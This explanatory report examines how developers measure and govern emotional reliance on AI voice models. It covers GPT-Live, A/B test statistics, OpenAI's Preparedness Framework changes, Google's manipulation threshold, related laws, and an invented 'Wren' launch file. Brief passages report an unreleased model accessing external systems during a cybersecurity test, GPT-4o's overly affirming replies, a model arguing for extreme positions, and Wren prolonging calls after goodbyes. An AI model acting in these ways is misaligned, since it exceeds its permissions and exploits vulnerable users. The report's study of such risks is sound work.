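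OpenAI didn't publish the sample size or error rates, so outsiders can't reproduce the number. It did explain that a detector for something so rare will produce some false alarms if it is to catch a useful share of real cases. Suppose 1,500 of a million users are truly attached. A detector that finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else will flag 1,200 attached people and about 1,000 others. The estimate would be 0.22% instead of 0.15%, and nearly half of the people flagged would be false alarms. A detector that missed more cases could give an estimate that was too low.

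The two published rates also give a rough estimate of how many of an attached user's messages show signs of attachment. If attached users send as many messages as other users, the share is about a fifth (0.03 ÷ 0.15). If they send five times as many, it is only 4%, and most of what they say looks ordinary.

OpenAI's 0.15% estimate covers a single week, so the share of users who show signs of emotional reliance over a year could be much higher. It also misses anyone who depends on ChatGPT without saying so. OpenAI gave no separate figure for voice, where emotional cues were more common, so 0.15% is a doubtful baseline for GPT-Live. OpenAI warns that its later measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones, so a developer would need to run the same detector on the old and new voices to compare them.

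### Live measurements during a launch

OpenAI measured how often its models gave undesired replies in sensitive conversations during live A/B tests of GPT-5.1, which gave different versions to different users at the same time. On emotional reliance, GPT-5.1 Instant did better than the August version of GPT-5 and worse than the October version, though statistical confidence in the October comparison was low. OpenAI warned that the error bars were wide because such replies are very rare and the tests were fairly small. It kept measuring after the launch to decide whether it needed further safeguards.

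An example shows how large these tests have to be. Take OpenAI's estimate that 0.03% of messages show heightened attachment, and suppose that 5% of the replies to them are undesired. That makes 15 undesired replies per million messages. A model that is 20% worse will give 18. With a million messages in each group, the expected difference is 3 and its standard error is:

√(15 + 18) ≈ 5.7

The real decline would be too small to distinguish from random variation. OpenAI would need about 29 million messages per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and more if the bad replies came from a few long conversations.

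The labels also add uncertainty. When clinicians rated replies for OpenAI's October 2025 update, they agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time. OpenAI estimated that the update cut undesired replies on emotional reliance by about 80% in live traffic. Clinicians judging difficult conversations found a 42% reduction, but they compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the live estimate compared it with the August version of GPT-5.

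All of these figures measure the quality of the model's replies. If the developer recorded when and how long people used the model and surveyed both groups, the same A/B test could show whether people with the new version talk for longer, use it later at night or find it harder to stop.

### Releasing a voice in stages

OpenAI first gave Advanced Voice Mode to a limited group of users, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT users complain about losing Standard voice mode*. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, had access to GPT-Live for a few weeks before its launch. Invited testers can find faults, but they are unlikely to resemble the people most at risk. OpenAI's launch documents include no measurements of attachment from the preview.

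A developer would learn more from a staged release if it chose the first users at random. Suppose 200,000 voice users agree to take part. Half get the new voice at once, and the other half keep the old one for eight weeks. If 0.15% of people with the old voice show signs of attachment at the end, that is 150 people. The developer would have an 80% chance of detecting a 35% increase, to about 202 people, in the group with the new voice. With 10,000 people in each group, the smallest increase it could reliably detect would be from 15 people to about 35.

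As in a trial, the developer should count everyone who received the new voice, including those who stopped using it. Comparing them with the group that has the old voice helps separate the new voice's effects from those of other events, since people may talk to an AI more in December or after alarming news whichever voice they have.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* argues that users should know about experiments on their emotional well-being and opt in to them. People who volunteer may be less private or less lonely than those who refuse. Randomly assigning the volunteers to different voices would still allow a fair comparison between the voices, but the result might not apply to everyone else.

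### Reactions when a model disappears

People may not realise how much they depend on a system until they lose it. OpenAI removed the GPT-4o text model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, restored it after protests, and retired it on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users chose it each day by then. Small (2026) reported in *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* that more than 21,000 people signed a petition to save it, and that one woman told the BBC she was in tears over the "death" of her AI husband.

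*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) analyzes 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o from August 2025 to March 2026. Posting peaked around GPT-4o's retirement in February. A language model labeled 22,879 of the posts as giving an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o. The most common reason, in 37% of those posts, was trust or the continuity of a relationship. Another 29% appealed to users' rights. The full set of posts came from 6,270 accounts, an average of about ten each, so the percentages describe the campaign rather than GPT-4o's users as a whole.

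An earlier study, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), covered nine days around the first removal. Of 1,482 posts, about 27% expressed attachment to the model and 13% described depending on it for practical tasks. Lai also found that the loss of choice helped turn private complaints into a collective protest. The size of a protest therefore partly reflects how a company removes a product, so it doesn't measure attachment alone.

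In a Harvard study described in *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026), Julian De Freitas and colleagues analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two chatbot updates, using the earlier posts as a baseline. The updates were Replika's removal of erotic roleplay in February 2023 and ChatGPT's switch to GPT-5 in August 2025. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT forum. Some users said their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else".

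Among posts that expressed this kind of loss, roughly 20% of those about Replika and 15% of those about ChatGPT mentioned mental health, with phrases such as "can't cope". These phrases aren't diagnoses, and people who post on Reddit are probably heavier users than average. De Freitas thinks attachment to an AI can give people a sense of security, so he doesn't regard it as a problem in itself. In his view, the danger is that a company's decisions can then hurt them.

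None of these studies separated voice users from text users. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that ChatGPT's voice ran on a similar but different model, which did not change in February 2026. The people who mourned GPT-4o that month had lost a text model, so their grief isn't evidence about the effects of Advanced Voice Mode.

The closest thing to a withdrawal test for voice came in September 2025, when OpenAI planned to retire Standard Voice Mode and leave only the more expressive Advanced Voice Mode, then dropped the plan after complaints. TechRadar's *OpenAI brings back Standard Voice Mode after ChatGPT users pushed back hard* quotes a user who found the newer voice over-acted: "The harder it tries to sound human, the more I notice it isn't". A post in the thread *Please don't retire standard voice* on OpenAI's forum described the emotional support people got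 from the older voice.

A few complaints can't show how many people felt this way, but they fit the finding that Standard Voice Mode had slightly more emotional cues, and they suggest that the most humanlike voice may not create the strongest attachment. A text model wrote Standard Voice Mode's replies, so the two voices also differed in wording, and some users may have been attached to the words more than the sound.

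A developer that plans to retire a voice could learn more by surveying a random sample of its users beforehand and again a month later. It should also consider how to say goodbye. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) studied online communities of AI companion users and found that users' reactions to losing a companion depended partly on how final the loss seemed and how human they considered the companion. The researchers knew of no platform that had deliberately designed an ending.

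### Privacy, control of the data and who bears the risk

Automatic labelling keeps staff from reading intimate conversations, but it still produces sensitive information. OpenAI linked the labels to survey answers through internal account identifiers so that it could follow heavy users over time and compare their conversations with their answers, though it did not connect either to any other data about those users. A record that Marta may be dependent on a chatbot is private even without a transcript. A less careful company could use such records to find its most attached customers and sell them more.

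Privacy also makes the results harder to check, because nobody can review a doubtful conversation to see whether the classifier got it right. For its GPT-Live tests, OpenAI used recordings that people had agreed to share. With users' consent, human reviewers could check the classifiers on similar recordings. But people with the most intimate conversations may be the least willing to share them, so the classifiers could look more accurate than they are.

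Outside researchers have much less data. OpenAI staff carried out the 2024 analysis of ChatGPT use, and their MIT colleagues advised on the survey questions. OpenAI published the classifiers' instructions, so others can apply the same method, but only to conversations they can obtain. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study based on Reddit posts and 18 interviews. The researchers found more signs of loneliness and depression in posts by Replika users than in posts by comparison groups.

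A company that controls the data also decides which questions to ask and when to publish the answers. OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment before the 2024 project, according to The New York Times' *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. OpenAI does not appear to have published results yet from the monitoring it promised with GPT-Live. An outside auditor could run the classifiers on the company's own systems and publish only the totals, which would reduce dependence on the company without exposing anyone's conversations.

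A more basic objection is that users of the first release bear the risk so that later users can be safer. Gizmodo's *OpenAI users launch movement to save most sycophantic version of ChatGPT* argued that OpenAI had a duty to prevent unhealthy attachment in the first place, though not to keep GPT-4o running. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026), an incident report with an AI-written summary, counts eight lawsuits alleging that the model's overly affirming replies contributed to suicides and mental health crises. The report doesn't single out voice.

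Some effects are too rare or too slow for any affordable trial to find, so refusing to learn from real users would leave later users at risk too. A staged release limits how many people are exposed to that risk. If a new voice raised the rate of heightened attachment by 35%, there would be about 50 extra cases in a first stage of 100,000 people, compared with about 79,000 among 150 million weekly users. Those first 50 people would still be worse off, which is a strong reason to finish the cheaper tests beforehand, tell early users what the company is measuring, and offer help to anyone who struggles to stop using the voice.

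## Deciding whether to launch, and with which safeguards

When OpenAI launched GPT-4o's voice in 2024, it had a written rule for what to do if a model proved highly persuasive, but none for if people became emotionally dependent on one. It dropped the persuasion rule in April 2025.

### Persuasion as a rated risk

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rated each tracked risk from low (not yet a significant problem) to critical. It rated GPT-4o's persuasion risk as low for voice and just barely medium for text.

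OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of the company's own safety leaders, rated GPT-4o medium risk for persuasion and low risk in the other three categories. A model's overall rating was its highest in any category, so OpenAI reported in the system card that GPT-4o was medium risk overall. Under the framework, a high rating, one level above medium, would have blocked the launch.

Emotional reliance had no rating, and OpenAI listed no safeguard against it.

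### The 2025 revision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes a risk in its tracked categories only if it meets five criteria. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused the same harm with the tools of 2021. The harm must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

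OpenAI concluded that persuasion didn't meet its criteria, but didn't specify which ones. Measurability is probably not the reason, since the company had measured persuasion in 2024. Although propaganda isn't new, holding a separate conversation with each of millions of voters is. The last criterion may be the hardest to meet. Nobody can rerun an election after voters change their minds back, but changes of opinion often fade and other people can argue back.

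Emotional reliance would probably fail the last criterion too, since it grows slowly and people may recover from it. But it might meet the criterion on size, because even a rare harm can affect thousands of people. For example, if 0.15% of 150 million weekly users were heavily attached, and 1% of those (an invented figure) came to grave harm, 2,250 people would be affected.

OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and supported state laws on tracing the origin of AI-made content.

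Restrictions on campaigning don't stop an assistant from favouring one side when nobody is campaigning, as the GPT-4o-based voice did in the experiment on feminism by Frantzi and colleagues. OpenAI's rules for model behaviour forbid manipulating political views, but the framework no longer requires the company to run pre-launch tests of how much a model changes them.

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) collected outside reactions to the update. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on AI ethics, objected that persuasion could be extremely dangerous for children, people who know little about AI, and people in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake given the growing persuasive power of language models. An anonymous safety researcher at another organisation thought it reasonable to rely on the terms of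 service because, he argued, persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

His argument has some merit, because nobody has agreed how many points of opinion change are too many. But the revised framework has a separate list of research categories, partly for capabilities that cannot yet be measured rigorously, and OpenAI left persuasion off that list as well. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical commentary, singled out the complete removal of persuasion as unacceptable. Later evidence has strengthened the critics' case. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI models of 2025 and 2026 out-persuaded elite debaters in text. Under the 2024 rules, OpenAI would have had to give such models a new persuasion rating.

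The revision also removed the labels "low" and "medium", which OpenAI said had no operational role. But the labels had been useful to outsiders, who would not otherwise have known that GPT-4o's text was riskier than its voice.

### The review of GPT-Live

Before GPT-Live's launch in July 2026, the Safety Advisory Group considered the three remaining categories: biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It decided that neither GPT-Live model could plausibly rate high in any of them without another model's help. OpenAI ran no self-improvement tests because both models were less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. A more natural voice is unlikely to make any of these three risks much worse, so the review covered little of what was new about the product.

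Tests of emotional reliance affected the product, since early red-teaming led OpenAI to make reliance a priority for safety work. But the company published no minimum score, so outsiders can't tell whether a worse result would have delayed the launch. After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o too flattering, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even when it couldn't measure them precisely. It didn't explain how that promise applied to GPT-Live.

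A test result matters more when it concerns a tracked category. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that the company's Astra model had reached the critical level for cybersecurity and therefore needed stronger safeguards. The framework may soon change again. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing another version in August, after an unreleased model accessed external systems during a cybersecurity test.

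### GPT-Live's safeguards in the order they act

Some of GPT-Live's safeguards shape what the model says, and others act on the conversation as it happens. The table lists them in order, with the evidence on emotional reliance that OpenAI published at launch.

| Safeguard | What it does | Evidence on emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Makes unsafe replies less likely | Grades for replies, which improved on synthetic prompts but not on real users' prompts |
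| Checks during speech | Look for unsafe content in what the user and the model say | None |
| Steering or interrupting | Moves the model towards a safer reply, or cuts it off | None |
| Safety messages | Play a spoken message or show sources of support on screen | None |
| Ending the call | Stops the conversation in higher-risk cases | None |
| Notices to parents | May alert a linked parent to signs of self-harm or suicidal intent in a teenager | None |

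Training is therefore the only one of the six safeguards with any published evidence, and that evidence concerns the model's replies. OpenAI has not shown that any of the six makes users less reliant. Its red teamers tested the model with the live checks switched off, and OpenAI published no figures for how often those checks catch a problem or raise a false alarm.

The live checks suit emergencies better than gradual changes. If Marta, the retired bookkeeper, told the voice she wanted to die, the system could offer her a crisis helpline during the call. If she chatted happily for two hours every night and never mentioned that she had stopped seeing her sister, the checks might find nothing unsafe to act on. Ending the call could even make things worse, because someone attached to the voice might be hurt or ring straight back.

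A developer could test a safeguard against gradual reliance, such as a suggestion to take a break after an hour, by showing it to a random half of consenting users. The developer would then compare how much time each group spent talking to the AI over a month and how much they saw other people. Total talking time matters because someone who ends one call early may make another.

Besides receiving notices, parents can stop a teenager from using the voice at all. OpenAI doesn't describe any notice about emotional reliance, and an adult's family gets no notices. Since 31 July 2026, OpenAI has also marked supported GPT-Live audio with an inaudible watermark that software can detect. This can help expose a recording that someone passes off as human, but it doesn't help a person who already knows they are talking to ChatGPT.

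### What other developers have published

Google added a manipulation threshold to its Frontier Safety Framework five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the threshold built on Google's research into how AI systems manipulate people.

Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in identified high-stakes contexts. The change must happen during interactions with the model, and Google must reasonably expect the change to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google tests a new frontier model before its first public release. If the model has reached the threshold, Google can release it only after documenting a case that its safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

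Google calls the manipulation threshold exploratory and expects it may change substantially. In April 2026 it introduced lower warning levels for some other risks, but not for manipulation. The threshold also concerns people misusing a model to manipulate others, so it may not cover an assistant that nobody is misusing but whose users gradually give up their friends.

Google has tested manipulation on a larger scale than OpenAI did in 2024. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies with more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. Researchers told an AI to manipulate people on subjects such as investments and dietary supplements. They measured how often it used manipulative tactics and whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour. The AI was least effective on health, and success on one subject did not predict success on another.

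On 26 March 2026, King named audio as a subject for future research. The same day, Google DeepMind published *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026), the model card for a new voice model. The company reasoned that the voice model was unlikely to reach any of the company's thresholds because its most capable model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had reached none.

That reasoning works well for cyberattacks, where the danger comes mostly from a model's knowledge and abilities. It is weaker for manipulation, because it depends on the assumption that speaking aloud adds little to the danger. The assumption may be right, since no experiment has shown that AI speech persuades people more than AI text. But Google relied on it while King still planned to investigate whether it was true.

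The voice model's card reports scores for reasoning about audio, following conversations and using software tools, but lists no test of attachment. It refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for risks and safeguards. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) includes harmful manipulation as one of four main risk areas.

Gemini 3.1 Flash Live is based on Gemini 3 Pro, and an outside test gives some reason for concern about that underlying model. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked models to argue for harmful positions, for example on radicalisation. Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request, while GPT and Claude models almost never complied on the most extreme topics. The voice version may behave differently, and the test measured whether a model would try to persuade, not whether it would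 succeed.

Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini Live API* promotes Affective Dialog, a feature that adapts replies to the user's emotional expressions. To learn whether this comforts people or makes them dependent, Google could randomly assign users to have the feature on or off for several weeks. The models change quickly. Google released Gemini 4 Live on 2 December 2026, about three months after its predecessor, and *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live, cutting voice response times* (McNeal, 2026) reports that it responds more than three times as fast.

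Other companies have published different kinds of evidence. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that 2.9% of conversations with its Claude chatbot were emotional, such as those seeking advice, counselling or companionship. That figure covers use after launch and doesn't separate voice from text. Sesame, a start-up whose voices attracted attention in 2025 for sounding lifelike, published tests in which listeners compared its synthetic speech with human recordings. These measured naturalness, which is a poor guide to attachment. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) includes tests of whether the model answers harmful requests and whether attackers can hijack it. Neither would show whether users were growing attached to a Grok voice.

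### Legal duties before launch

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to assess manipulation. Companies can sign it to help show that they meet the EU AI Act's requirements for the most capable models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a template for company safety frameworks (2025) that lists harmful manipulation as one of four main risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. Another METR template from 2025 follows the code's safety chapter and has headings for rigorous evaluations, outside assessors and monitoring after release. Companies that have signed the code must assess these risks and report on them to the EU's AI Office before putting a covered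 model on the market.

The code mainly addresses manipulation that is large-scale or targets important decision-makers, so it fits political persuasion better than one person's dependence on a voice. Because the code applies to models, a developer that adds a new voice to a model it has already assessed may have less to report than one releasing a new model.

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over repeated conversations. It exempts certain stand-alone voice-command devices that do neither and are unlikely to provoke an emotional response. Before letting people use a companion chatbot, an operator must have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide and for referring people at risk to crisis services. It must also make clear that the chatbot is AI if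 a reasonable person might think otherwise. At least every three hours, it must remind users it knows to be children to take a break. The law does not require operators to test whether users become emotionally reliant on the chatbot.

China's internet regulator addressed dependence more directly in its December 2025 draft rules on humanlike AI services. The draft would bar providers from designing a service to replace users' social lives or make them dependent. Providers would have to assess users' emotions and dependence, step in when someone showed signs of addiction, and remind people to pause after two hours of continuous use. When launching a humanlike service, they would also have to assess its safety and submit a report to the provincial authorities. The final rules may differ in detail. Assessing dependence would require closely monitoring users' intimate conversations, which would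 seriously intrude on their privacy.

### How strict a launch rule should be

Supporters of strict rules can point out that a voice may reach millions of users before anyone notices a harm that develops slowly, and that the developer profits when people keep talking. Miranda Bogen, who directs an AI governance centre, told Goldman and Kahn that "voluntary commitments only go so far". She worried about companies giving less priority to certain risks just as AI systems seemed to be getting closer to posing them.

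However, delaying a launch also has drawbacks. GPT-Live-1 did better than Advanced Voice Mode on real users' prompts about self-harm, and delaying its launch by eight weeks for a trial of emotional reliance would have left people using the older voice. A developer could reduce this drawback by running the trial alongside other launch work or releasing the new voice to a limited group.

Strict rules could also keep a useful product from people who have few alternatives. A blind person may use a voice all day because reading a screen is slow or impossible. Someone with a stammer may find a voice that waits through pauses much easier to use than one that interrupts them. Both depend on the product for practical reasons, as other people depend on a car, but a rule based only on minutes of use would wrongly classify them as emotionally reliant.

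The possible benefit to lonely people is harder to weigh. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warmer chatbots did not detectably improve mental health. But that result is an average and comes from typed conversations, so some lonely people may still benefit from a voice.

Developers can avoid much of this conflict by being strictest about particular behaviours. A voice can read a blind person their post without sighing when they say goodnight, and people who stammer don't benefit when it claims to be lonely. Developers can fix such behaviours cheaply before launch. A month-long trial makes more sense for a new kind of voice, such as the first full-duplex one, than for every small update.

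### A launch file for an invented voice

Suppose a developer wants to replace its turn-based voice with Wren, an expressive full-duplex one. The developer's staff write a launch file, which sets out the test results and what the developer will do about them. They choose the limits before testing. In every row, a positive difference means Wren did worse than the comparison.

| Test | Limit | Difference (95% interval) | Decision |
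|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that encourage reliance, 1,000 real users' prompts per voice | 3 points above the old voice | −1 point (−3.8 to 1.8) | Proceed |
| Starting a new topic after the user says goodbye, 400 test calls per voice | 3 points above the old voice | 12 points (7.6 to 16.4) | Fix before any release |
| Change in policy opinions, 1,570 people per group | 2 points above the same model in text | −0.5 points (−1.9 to 0.9) | Proceed |
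| Emotional dependence after four weeks, 400 people per voice | 0.10 standard deviations above the old voice | 0.06 (−0.02 to 0.14) | Do not release to everyone yet |

Red teamers found the goodbye problem when they noticed that Wren kept asking them questions as they tried to leave. The reply test had missed it because it used only transcripts. In later test calls, Wren did this 18% of the time, compared with 6% for the old voice. After engineers retrained Wren, the rate fell to 5% in another 400 calls. The difference from the old voice was now −1 percentage point, with an interval from −4.2 to 2.2, so Wren met the limit.

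The persuasion result shows only that Wren is unlikely to be much more persuasive than the same model in text. Both could still be very persuasive. If Wren shifted people's views by 5.5 points and the text version by 6, the developer would have good reason to stop both from arguing for one side of a political question unless the user asked them to.

The trial is the hardest result to interpret. It hasn't shown that Wren is acceptable, because the interval for the difference in dependence reaches 0.14, which is above the limit of 0.10. The difference is not statistically significant, but that doesn't show that Wren had no effect. If the estimate stayed at 0.06, the developer would need about 1,700 people per voice to bring the top of the interval down to the limit.

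The trial also has gaps that a larger sample of the same kind wouldn't fill. All 800 participants were adults, and only seven talked to Wren for more than an hour a day. They used Wren before engineers fixed the goodbye problem. The fixed version may create less dependence, but the developer has no evidence of that yet.

These results would justify a limited release to adults. The developer invites users to take part, explains what it is measuring, and randomly assigns 100,000 volunteers to Wren and another 100,000 to the old voice. It sets a new limit for the eight-week release, allowing the share of people who show signs of heightened attachment to be at most 35% higher with Wren than with the old voice. Teenagers keep the old voice until the developer has evidence about how Wren affects them.

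Suppose 150 people with the old voice and 153 with Wren show such signs at the end. The rate with Wren is 2% higher, and the 95% interval runs from 19% lower to 28% higher. The whole interval is below the limit, so the developer can offer Wren to all adults and keep measuring.

If the count with Wren is 195 instead, the rate is 30% higher, with an interval from 5% to 61%. The estimate is below the limit, but the true increase could be well above it. There is also now good evidence that Wren increases attachment. The developer should stop adding users and change the voice. It should also give the 100,000 people who have Wren several weeks' notice before removing it, and offer help to those who find it hard to give up.
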